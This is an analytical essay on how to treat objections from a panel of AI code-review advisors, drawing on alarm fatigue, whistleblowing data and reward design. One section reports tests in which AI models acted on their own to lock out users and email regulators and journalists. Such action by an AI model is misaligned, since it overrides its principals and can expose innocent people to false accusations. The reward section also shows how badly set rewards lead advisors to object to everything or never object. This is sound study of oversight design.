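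The monitors also produced a situation similar to a lone advisor's objection. Each monitor recorded the heart's electrical signal from seven angles, called leads. In eight of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, interference had spoiled six leads, and only the seventh showed that the alarm was false. The bedside screen normally displayed just two leads, and often neither was the clean one.

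Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. They also describe a death that drew public attention in 2010. A patient's monitor gave several low heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators attributed the death partly to alarm fatigue, in which staff stop noticing or responding to alarms because there are so many.

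### Warnings that doctors override

Drug-safety software provides better evidence about responses, because it records what the doctor does. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the software shows a warning, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override about 80% of these warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90%.

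Doctors who override most warnings may still be paying attention to them. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, only 28 of 382 drug warnings (7.3%) were clinically relevant, almost the same share as in the payment example. A doctor who overrode 90% of those warnings could have been making good decisions. The researchers deliberately chose types of warning that doctors often overrode, so the relevant share is probably higher among drug warnings in general. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of various kinds of drug warning. Depending on the study, experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

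Doctors sometimes override warnings they should heed. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, experts examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often and judged 158 (32%) inappropriate, including some that put patients at risk of heart damage or dangerously low blood pressure.

It is less clear how much harm this does, since only five of the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes. Override rates also vary a lot between hospitals. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* analyzes Saudi Arabian data on 46,212 warnings and finds that physicians overrode only 22% to 29%, depending on the type of visit. Alarm fatigue is a risk, but the company can't assume that its overseer will ignore four in five objections just because some doctors ignore that many warnings.

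### The cry-wolf effect

Laboratory experiments can show how people respond when only the precision of an alarm changes. In 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote about the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding after many false alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this effect in four experiments with 256 people.

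In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. The system caught 80% of the bad containers and gave a false alarm on 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were bad so that, depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were right. The students learned these figures in advance but had no way to check an individual alarm.

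By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to only about 16% of them on average, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all. Individual students varied widely, though. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly every one.

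Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had found a more uniform pattern. They gave 138 students a demanding task along with alarms that were right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. About 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

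Probability matching would be a bad strategy for the payment overseer. With 242 disputed changes a day and a precision of 8%, the overseer would examine about 20 of them. If the overseer couldn't tell which objections were more likely to be right, those 20 would contain fewer than two of the day's 20 faults.

Ignoring nearly every alarm was sensible for some of the students in the chemical plant. They lost two points whether they missed a bad container or reacted to a false alarm, so they scored better by ignoring any alarm that was right less than half the time. Ignoring alarms also left them more time for the arithmetic. For the payment overseer, however, a double-charging fault costs far more than a check, so even an 8% chance of a fault can be worth acting on.

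The experiments differ on how low precision has to be before people respond less. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), people still responded quickly when 39% of warnings were right but slowed down markedly at 25%. In the chemical plant experiment, some students were already ignoring most alarms at 50%. This threshold probably depends on the rewards and on people's other work, so the company would have to measure it for its own overseer.

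False alarms may also make people trust an alarm system less when it is silent. Manzey and colleagues distinguish compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (doing nothing when it is silent). Some studies found that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed faults mainly reduce reliance, while others found that false alarms reduce both. If false alarms do reduce both, an overseer who is tired of false objections might also start rechecking changes that all five advisors approved.

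People can also make the opposite mistake of depending too much on an aid. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, research including a 2007 study by Wickens and Dixon found that an automated aid stops helping below around 75% reliability, yet people may keep depending on it when they would do better to ignore it. Reliability here is different from the share of alarms that are right, and 75% corresponds to an aid that catches 75% of faults and gives a false alarm on 25% of sound cases. Each payment advisor does much better than such an aid, even though only a quarter of its flags are right. If the overseer treats the panel as one alarm that sounds when anyone objects, the panel catches almost every fault and gives a false alarm on 23% of sound changes, so it is still well worth listening to despite its low precision.

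### One dissenter among three AI advisors

These alarms came from a single system, but the payment overseer also sees how many advisors disagree. Tsuchiya and Baba tested panels of three as well as the panels of five described earlier. The advisors were simple statistical models, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the panel majority's. It shows how often participants switched when the majority was right, and how often they kept their own answer when the majority was wrong.

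| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous panel | Switched to a correct majority: one dissenter | Kept own correct answer: unanimous panel | Kept own correct answer: one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Speed dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Participants stuck to their first answer more often when one advisor dissented, whether that answer was right or wrong. On the income task, this helped in 39 more of every 100 cases in which the majority was wrong, and hurt in 44 more of every 100 cases in which it was right. If the dissent caused the whole difference, it would have improved accuracy on that task only if the majority was wrong in more than 53% of these disagreements. The break-even point for the other two tasks was about 40%.

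Participants who had disagreed with the majority ended up being right 6 to 9 percentage points less often when the panel was split than when it was unanimous. Tsuchiya and Baba describe this gap as not significant, although their table marks it as significant for incomes. The comparison suggests that a bare vote count gives people a reason to hesitate without helping them see who is right. It doesn't show that dissent did harm, because the split panels probably had harder cases, as with the panels of five.

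Their confidence changed in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 6, average confidence about incomes rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous advice and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after a split. Lower confidence is reasonable if the split shows that a case is hard, but it helps only if the person then finds out more. The payment overseer can do that by running a test, while the participants could only read the explanations and decide.

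The experiment also took less than an hour, and each participant judged only 50 cases, so it can't show whether a lone dissenter would still make people hesitate after months of objections that were mostly wrong.

Showing a second opinion only on request can reduce the number of disagreements people see. In a third experiment by Lu and colleagues, 336 people judged film reviews with help from an AI model, and some of them could request a second opinion. Those who did so at least once followed the model less when it was wrong, without following it less when it was right. But this happened only when the second opinion usually agreed with the model, and people who ask for second opinions may differ from those who don't.

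Leaving out a minority objection is a poor way to handle safety warnings, because an overseer who sees four approvals may have no reason to ask for a fifth opinion. Sasahara and colleagues recommend that a system that combines several opinions into one answer should still show any minority warning of a serious risk.

### Removing objections and grading the rest

The simplest remedy is to remove objections that nobody can act on. In one of the San Francisco units, monitors also sounded alarms for changes in the heart signal that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. Such a change has to last at least a minute to count as a sign of reduced blood supply, but 91% of the 6,196 alarms were shorter than that, so a one-minute delay would have removed them. Another patient, with a permanently irregular heartbeat, set off more than 30,000 alarms in six days, many of them because the heart rate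 was slightly above the default limit. Nobody had adjusted the settings for that patient. Drew and colleagues recommend delays, settings that fit the patient, and an alarm only when an irregular rhythm starts or stops, but they didn't test these changes.

The payment company could do the same with repeated objections. If the advisors object to every change in an old module because of a known weakness, the overseer needs to hear about that weakness only once, unless a change makes it worse.

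Removing some warnings can lead people to accept more of the rest, but the results are mixed. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose staff received an average of 48 warnings per admission, 92% of them unimportant. A redesign cut the number by 75%, and staff accepted more of the warnings that remained. If all the removed warnings were unimportant, the share of important ones would have risen from 8% to 32%. Removing warnings at random would have left the share at 8% and given staff little more reason to trust them. However, the 2024 review found that doctors still overrode most warnings after hospitals had greatly reduced the number.

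Grading lets the company keep weak objections without having each one interrupt the overseer. Under the rates used earlier, each advisor raises a specific objection to 60% of faulty changes and 1% of sound ones, and a vague objection to another 20% and 4%. The company could send the two kinds to separate lists:

| Disputed changes per day | Five independent advisors | Four copies and a fifth advisor |
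|---|---|---|
| At least one specific objection | 68, of which 29% are faulty | 36, of which 46% are faulty |
| Only vague objections | 174, of which 0.1% are faulty | 78, of which 3% are faulty |

The first list contains almost every fault when the advisors are independent. With four copies, the second list still contains two or three faults a day, so the company shouldn't discard it. Before involving a person, the company could ask the advisors to name the step that fails, or it could run an automatic test.

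O'Sullivan and colleagues found that sorting warnings by severity and adding details about the patient were common ways to reduce alert fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes one patient-specific warning, which appeared when a patient's genes made certain painkillers riskier. Prescribers accepted it in 1,479 of 2,361 cases (63%). That is much higher than the usual rate for drug warnings, though the study doesn't compare it with a general warning about the same drugs. When the patient had taken such painkillers before, prescribers accepted only 40% of the warnings.

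Grades lose their value if people set them too high. The San Francisco monitors already had four levels, from a silent message to three repeated beeps. The manufacturer had set one fairly harmless rhythm to the silent level, but the hospital had raised it to two beeps, which produced 4,361 audible alarms in a month. About 95% were false, and the true ones needed no treatment. The payment company should therefore check how often objections of each grade turn out to be right and lower any grade the results don't justify.

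### Making each objection quick to check

The students in the chemical plant ignored so many alarms partly because they couldn't check them. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants compare an alarm with the underlying data, which took some time away from the other task. This sharply reduced the cry-wolf effect, even in a third experiment where checking took more effort. But adding another task in the fourth experiment changed how people responded.

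Making objections quicker to check would probably help the payment company most. An objection should arrive with the line of code that fails, the relevant page of the bank's documentation and, if possible, a test that the overseer can start with one click. If a check takes one minute instead of ten, 242 objections take about four hours instead of 40. That still leaves little time for other work, so quick checks are best combined with removal and grading.

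### A daily limit

The company could also limit how many objections reach the overseer each day. Research cited in the article on shared decision support found that doctors paid less attention to each warning when each visit had more of them, which somewhat supports a limit. But a limit helps only if the company chooses well which objections to show.

Suppose the overseer can examine 40 changes a day. If those are the first 40 to draw an objection, they will include about three of the 20 faults. If the software instead ranks changes by number of objectors, and the advisors are independent, the top 40 will include almost all 20. But if four of the five advisors are copies of each other, changes flagged by all four copies would fill the list, and the fifth advisor's lone objections would never appear.

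To prevent this, the company could reserve ten of the 40 places for specific lone objections. In the case with four copies, the fifth advisor raises about 12 of these a day and is right about two or three, so ten places would catch about two faults a day that the ranking would hide. The company could also give each advisor its own limit, so that one oversensitive advisor can't crowd out the others. Neither limit should apply to actions that can't be undone, such as deleting payment records.

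The company also needs a rule for changes that don't make the list. It could release them to a small share of customers first and include some of them in its random audits. Otherwise, the limit would cause changes to be approved just because nobody had time to read the objections to them.

### Feedback and planted faults

An overseer who never learns how objections turned out can't know how much to trust them. Before their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave students 100 practice rounds in which a buzzer sounded after every wrong decision. Afterwards, most students could estimate the system's hits, misses and false alarms quite accurately, but they still ignored many of the alarms if few of them were right. Feedback can correct an overseer's opinion of the panel, but it won't make weak objections more persuasive. It should include how serious the faults were, because a report that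 92% of objections were wrong could easily discourage an overseer who doesn't also see what the other 8% prevented.

The company can test whether the overseer is still paying attention by adding changes with known faults to the queue, without telling the overseer which they are, and counting how often the overseer dismisses an advisor's objection to them. Two a day would give 20 results in ten working days. If the overseer dismissed three of the 20 objections, the estimated dismissal rate would be 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 38%, so the company should collect more results before drawing conclusions about one person.

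Planting many faults might also make the overseer respond more often. In the chemical plant study, the researchers raised the precision of the alarms only by adding more bad containers, and the students responded to a larger share of the alarms. Planting 20 faults a day would raise the share of disputed changes that are faulty from 8% to 15%. But at ten minutes per check, the extra checks would add more than three hours of work a day, and the effect might fade once the overseer knew that half of the faults were artificial.

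The software has to block every planted change from release, even if the overseer approves it. Some of the planted changes should contain faults that only one advisor catches, and the company can find such faults in its own records. An overseer may respond well to objections from three advisors but dismiss nearly every objection from only one, and a test that uses only obvious faults wouldn't reveal this.

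## When the objection is a report of wrongdoing

Suppose four advisors approve a change, but the fifth reports that it sends a small share of refunds to an account owned by the engineer who wrote the change. A simulated bank can show whether a retry charges a customer twice, but not who owns an account or why the money goes there. To find that out, the overseer needs the account records, the ticket that requested the change and the messages about it, and the engineer may be able to edit all of them.

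The accused may also be the person who receives the report. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, gives some idea of how often that could happen. Managers committed the fraud in 41% of the cases and owners or executives in another 16%, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026).

A false report could also cost an innocent engineer their job.

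### What the other advisors' silence means

The four approvals may mean only that nobody asked the other advisors to look for theft. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants routine office tasks with documents that contained a suspicious message. The assistants rarely mentioned the message unless their instructions told them to report such things, even when they had clearly read it.

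To see how much this matters, suppose that one change in 10,000 diverts money, and that the fifth advisor reports 90% of those changes and 0.1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 changes, it makes nine correct reports and about 100 false ones, so a report is right about 8% of the time. The other advisors' silence then changes the probability as follows:

| What the other four advisors did | Probability that the report is right |
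|---|---|
| Nobody has consulted them | 8% |
| Judged only whether the change was safe; each would mention a diversion 20% of the time | 3.6% |
| Traced where every refund goes; each would catch a diversion 80% of the time, but the four are copies | 1.8% |
| Traced where every refund goes; each would catch a diversion 80% of the time, independently | 0.014% |

The overseer should therefore ask the other advisors to list every account that can receive a refund under the new code. This question doesn't accuse anyone, and it is specific enough that silence would be informative.

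Even an 8% chance of theft justifies spending an hour discreetly checking the account records. Suspending the engineer requires far stronger evidence. If wrongly suspending an honest engineer is nine times as bad as leaving a dishonest one in place while the check continues, suspension is justified only when the probability of theft is above 90%.

### How often people's reports are right

NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines, publishes the largest set of figures on reports by people. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. A report counts as substantiated if the organisation's own investigation finds it at least partly correct.

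| NAVEX (hotline vendor) data | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, median organisation | 41% | 45% | 46% | 44% |
| Named reports, median organisation | 47% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Misuse or theft of assets | 67% | 70% | 77% | 74% |
| Accounting and auditing | 53% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| Bribery and corruption | 40% | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Retaliation | 17% | 16% | 18% | 16% |

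The rate for anonymous reports stayed at 33% or 34% throughout. One likely reason for the gap is that investigators can question a named reporter. In the median organisation in 2025, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system to follow up.

NAVEX calculates these rates after leaving out every report that the organisation closed for lack of information. If a company receives 100 reports, confirms 35, rejects 45 and closes 20 for lack of information, its substantiation rate is 44%, although it has confirmed only 35% of the reports. The middle half of organisations had rates between 28% and 62% in 2025, so a company that assumes its own rate is 44% could easily be far off.

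A substantiated report is one that managers believed after an investigation, but it may not be true. The difference matters because managers believe some kinds of report more often than others. The accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied an earlier set of NAVEX data, covering more than two million reports made to over 1,000 American companies between 2004 and 2017. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), they state that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports than firsthand ones. That is a relative difference, so if managers substantiated 30% of firsthand reports, they would substantiate about 44% of secondhand ones. The abstract of Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), which describes later work on the same reports, puts the secondhand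 rate at nearly twice the firsthand one.

Stubben and Welch think the mix of reports explains much of this. People make petty complaints about things that happened to them, but rarely on someone else's behalf. People with firsthand knowledge of serious misconduct may also stay silent because they took part in it. The later research adds that managers believed secondhand reporters were trying to help and had checked their information. A manager's view of the reporter's motive can therefore affect whether a report counts as substantiated.

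An AI advisor's report is nearly always secondhand, since it comes from documents. That doesn't make it more credible, because an AI that reads every change doesn't have a person's reluctance to pass on something trivial.

### What heavier reporting predicts

Companies that receive more internal reports tend to have less legal trouble, according to research by Stubben and Welch. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives their early estimates. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of an internal reporting system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements. The use of internal systems had no detectable link with the number of reports to regulators. In their 2020 article, which the anti-corruption research centre U4 cites in a guide to internal reporting, they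 found that government fines and lawsuits also fell as internal reports rose.

This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Companies that used their systems heavily were also more profitable and had stronger corporate governance, and good management could explain both the reporting and the lower legal costs. Still, the result is a good reason not to judge a reporting system by how few reports it receives. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) describes managers who reacted to a high volume of reports by changing the hotline's phone number, ignoring reports or punishing the people who made them.

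They also found that reports with few details were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. According to compliance officers, some employees submit a vague report to see whether anyone will listen, and give the details only when they meet someone they trust. An AI advisor has no comparable reason to hold back, so the overseer can ask it for details such as the account number and the line of code. If it can't provide them, the report deserves little weight.

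### Who detects fraud, and what it costs them

Employees detect a large share of fraud, though not most of it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined the alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the process of exposing it, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For example, they credit the Enron case to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to the Enron employee Sherron Watkins.

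In the 2009 manuscript of the article, Dyck and colleagues report that employees revealed 17% of the 216 cases. The media and regulators outside the financial markets each revealed 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator of American stock markets, 7%. Employees did well because they came across evidence in their ordinary work. Money also made a difference. Someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare, where employees detected 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

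According to Professional Security, 43% of the frauds in the 2026 fraud examiners' study came to light after a tip. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) attributes 55% of the tips to employees, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds.

These figures show the share of known frauds that were discovered through a report. They don't measure how often reports are right, and they exclude undiscovered frauds.

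Reporting wrongdoing can harm the person who does it. In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, 45% of the employees who exposed a fraud did not identify themselves. Of those who were named, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These are the employees' own allegations, but fear of such treatment probably keeps many people quiet. Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, and conclude that programmes for people who report violations of AI regulations should offer rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymity and advice, and have enough staff to handle the reports.

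Employers rarely confirm reports of retaliation, which have the lowest substantiation rate of the 24 types of report in the NAVEX data, at 16%. Many of these complaints may be mistaken, and it is hard to prove why a manager dismissed someone. But the organisation is also investigating an accusation against its own managers, and the rate alone can't show which explanation matters most.

### What these rates say about AI reports

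The company can't use the human figures as the base rate for an AI advisor's reports. A person who considers reporting a colleague usually thinks about the risk first and stays silent about weak suspicions. An AI advisor has no career to risk and can examine every change, so it may report on much weaker evidence. The company has to estimate the rate from its own records, as with any other objection.

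The lessons about handling reports apply more directly. The accused may try to influence the investigation no matter who reports the suspicion, and an AI advisor is easy to silence. The engineer might only need to remove it from the panel or change its instructions. The company should prevent anyone named in a report from doing either while the case is open.

### Tests in which models reported to outsiders

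Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's capabilities and risks, describes tests in which the model's users were involved in serious wrongdoing. When the model could run commands on a computer and its instructions included something like "take initiative" or "act boldly", it frequently decided on its own to lock users out of systems or send mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

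In one scenario, the model worked for a simulated drug company and found plans to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. After a simple question from a simulated user, it investigated and emailed the Food and Drug Administration, copying the news organisation ProPublica, before the user could step in. Its instructions had told it to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures. Anthropic noted that earlier models did this too, though somewhat less readily. When the programmer Simon Willison ran his own version of SnitchBench, a public test of this behaviour, Claude Opus 4 tried to send two emails to American health officials.

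Researchers later tested what makes a model more or less likely to report wrongdoing. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of ethnic minorities in Myanmar. They counted the model as whistleblowing if it added its concerns to the email, which meant disclosing them to investors but not necessarily to the authorities.

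| Version of the test | Rate of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Original | 65% |
| Ethical content removed | 35% |
| Several motives for disclosure removed together | about 3% |
| Surveillance content replaced with ordinary business | 0% |
| Email addressed to the board | 88% |
| Email addressed to a reporter | 29% |
| Email addressed to a regulator | 23% |
| Email addressed to landlords | 11% |

The model disclosed most to people with money at stake and much less to those who could hold the company to account. It also gave many reasons at once, and the one it mentioned most did not have the largest effect. Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, never disclosed anything in this test. So an overseer can't infer how one model would behave from another's silence or stated motive.

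Anthropic also studied whistleblowing with Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that whether a model disclosed wrongdoing depended heavily on how much autonomy it had and whether the fictional organisation's leaders were complicit. Some models tried to report conduct that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as discharging clean water into the ocean. The researchers suspect that models often respond to familiar story cues about corporate misconduct without weighing the harm.

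All of these were simulations, and many were designed to provoke the behaviour. They show that models can report to outsiders, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Planted and incomplete evidence

Anthropic warned in the system card that this behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. The payment advisor could easily make this mistake. For example, the finance department may have asked the engineer to set up the account for testing refunds, in an email the advisor never received. The advisor's accusation would then be false even though its facts were correct.

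A colleague with a grudge could also plant evidence by adding the engineer's account number to a settings file and waiting for an advisor to find and report it. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that malicious actors could also exploit a reporting channel to extract privileged information from a system.

Adding advisors doesn't help against a good forgery, because advisors who read the same forged file may all report the same innocent engineer. If somebody frames an engineer once for every five real thefts, one report in six will be wrong even if the advisors never misread a document. To detect the forgery, the overseer needs a record that the forger couldn't change.

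### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage saying that if Claude won't do all or part of a task, it should be open about that and act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons. The January 2026 version of the constitution also lets it raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It can report a concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to approve this has done so.

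The constitution tells Claude to rule out whistleblowing to outsiders for now unless it has such approval. Anthropic accepts that whistleblowing without approval could be justified in principle if the misconduct is severe and Claude has exhausted other options. But Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and it notes that mistakes could be serious and that society isn't set up to deal with such reports.

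OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Under the September 2025 version, a model may politely push back against a request but should respect the user's final decision. It also should not take on goals that its instructions don't imply, such as enforcing laws or morality through whistleblowing.

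OpenAI expects more of its human staff. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks employees who aren't sure whether something is misconduct to "tell us anyway". That low threshold makes sense for reports that stay inside the company, where a mistaken one can do less damage.

Both sets of rules depend heavily on what the overseer has authorised, so the payment company should tell every advisor to report suspected wrongdoing and name the channel to use. Otherwise, an advisor that notices the diverted refunds may withhold approval of the change without explaining why, or may not mention the refunds at all.

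### Whether models should report outside the organisation

The main argument for outside reporting is that AI systems may see evidence that nobody else does. Strange Attractor's *AIs as Whistleblowers* notes that AI agents inside a company can read its files and internal messages, and AI monitors can read the logs of people and other AI systems. It argues that developers could probably train models to investigate suspicions and match their reports to the strength of the evidence. Nobody has yet optimised models for this, so the poor judgement seen in current tests may be weak evidence of what is possible.

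Internal channels can also fail when the people who run them are guilty. *Whistleblowing and the machine* adds that an AI agent has at least two masters, its producer and its user, and either could be the wrongdoer. A report about the producer might have to go to an auditor, the user or a regulator to have any effect.

The strongest argument against letting an advisor report suspicions to the authorities is the number of false accusations. If 1,000 companies each reviewed 100,000 changes a year with an advisor like the one above, and it reported every suspicion, the authorities would receive about 9,000 correct reports and 100,000 false ones. An investigator who could clear ten a day would need more than 10,000 working days. Each false report would also reveal confidential information about an honest person, and the company couldn't take it back. Users might then stop giving AI systems the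 documents those systems need.

Better training could reduce these numbers. If the advisor falsely reported only one honest change in 100,000, about 90% of its reports would be right. Reaching that rate in tests wouldn't be enough, though, because test cases seldom include someone trying to frame a colleague.

For now, the case for letting a model choose an outside recipient is weak. A company can get much of the benefit by choosing one itself in advance, such as an external auditor who receives any report that names a senior manager. Dishonest executives are unlikely to appoint one voluntarily, so the law may need to require it. U4 describes a precedent for human reports, a European Union directive that obliges organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal whistleblowing channels.

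### A procedure for handling a report

The payment company could handle the report about refunds in this order:

1. **Choose the recipients before there is a report.** At least two people should receive each one, including someone outside the engineering department. Anyone the report names, or who reports to that person, takes no part in the case. If it names a senior manager, it goes to the external auditor. Advisors should have no ability to email anyone else.
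2. **Preserve the evidence before the accused learns of the report.** The recipients copy the code, the ticket, the access logs and the advisor's full session, including every document it received. They store the copies where neither the engineer nor any advisor can change them, and note who has had access.
3. **Limit the harm without accusing anyone.** They hold the change for a routine review and, if it is already live, pause refunds to the account. They don't suspend the engineer on the strength of the advisor's report.
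4. **Ask the other advisors a neutral question.** In new sessions, each one lists the accounts that can receive refunds. If all of them name the engineer's account, that supports the advisor's reading of the code, but it says nothing about the engineer's intent.
5. **Verify the claim from a source that neither the accused nor the model controls.** The bank can confirm who owns the account and what money it has received. The finance department can say whether it asked for a test account. A person should get these answers directly, because an advisor's summary of a bank statement is not independent evidence.
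6. **Hear the engineer before deciding.** The investigators show the engineer the evidence and check any explanation in the same way. Somebody with no stake in the outcome then decides, and gives the reasons in writing.
7. **Record the outcome precisely.** Useful categories are theft confirmed, facts correct but conduct innocent, facts wrong, evidence planted and undetermined. Undetermined cases stay in the total, so that the company doesn't overstate how often reports are right. If the report was false, the record should clear the engineer by name, and everyone who heard the accusation should learn that it was wrong.

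## Training AI systems to object usefully

An instruction to speak up can make advisors withhold less, but training determines what they gain from objecting. Suppose a developer gives the payment advisor b points for a correct objection, takes away c points for a wrong one, and gives nothing for an approval. If the advisor puts the probability of a fault at p, an objection earns it pb − (1 − p)c on average. Objecting therefore pays when

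p > c / (b + c)

If b and c are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the payment advisor would stop raising flags because only 25% of them are right. But when a pause costs $10,000 and a fault costs $2 million, the overseer wants to hear about any change with more than a 0.5% chance of a fault. To match that threshold, b has to be 199 times c. This is also the ratio of what the company saves from a justified pause ($1.99 million) to what it loses from a needless one ($10,000).

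### Rewards that lead to constant objection or silence

If there is no penalty for wrong objections, the threshold for objecting is zero. Out of 1,000 changes, the payment advisor makes 16 correct objections if it judges each change and 20 if it objects to all of them. It therefore gets more reward by objecting to everything, but those objections give the overseer no information.

Rewarding an advisor for agreeing with the majority teaches it never to object. Suppose four of five advisors are copies of one model, and the fifth has found what looks like a fault in a proposed change. There is a 25% chance that the fault is real, but a 77% chance that the copies will approve the change, so the fifth advisor gets more reward on average by approving it too.

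Even a ratio of 199 to 1 can produce constant objection. Since 2% of changes are faulty, an advisor that knew nothing about a change would estimate a 2% chance of a fault, which is above the 0.5% threshold, and would object every time. The payment advisor narrowly avoids this because the changes it approves have about a 0.4% chance of a fault. If it caught 75% of faults instead of 80%, that chance would be 0.53%, and it would do better to object to everything. The right ratio also depends on what the overseer does with an objection. If each objection leads to a full review, and the alternative is a quick simulation, the threshold is 1.1% and b should be just under 87 times c.

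### Stating the threshold in the request

One way to avoid retraining the advisor for every threshold is to include the threshold in the request. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for tests of factual knowledge. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.5%, the penalty is 1/199 of a point, the same ratio as before.

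An earlier attempt to train a model this way failed because the model behaved almost the same whatever threshold it was given. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure largely to a step in the training method. In reinforcement learning, a model tries several answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The usual method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. Each right answer scores 1, and each wrong answer scores −0.11 with a threshold of 10% or −9 with a threshold of 90%. After the division, right answers score +1 and wrong answers score −1 in both cases, so the threshold has no effect.

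The RLEC method leaves out the division and gradually scales down the rewards at high thresholds, where large penalties could destabilise training. When the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

It is unclear whether this would work for payment changes. To approve a change at the overseer's threshold, an advisor must be more than 99.5% sure it is sound. RLEC's training used thresholds up to 90%, and its tests went up to 95%.

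### Scoring a probability

The developer can avoid choosing a threshold altogether by asking for the probability of a fault and scoring it with a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, an advisor gets its best average score by stating what it actually believes. For the Brier score, suppose the advisor believes the probability is q but states p. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

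The penalty is lowest when p equals q. The overseer can then compare the stated probability with whatever threshold the present decision requires.

The Brier score is closely related to the threshold rewards. Let y be 1 if the change is faulty and 0 if it is sound. At a threshold of t, give the advisor 1 − t points for a correct objection and −t for a wrong one, and count any stated probability above t as an objection. Adding up the points over all thresholds and doubling the total gives

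2∫₀ᵖ (y − t) dt = 2py − p² = y − (p − y)²

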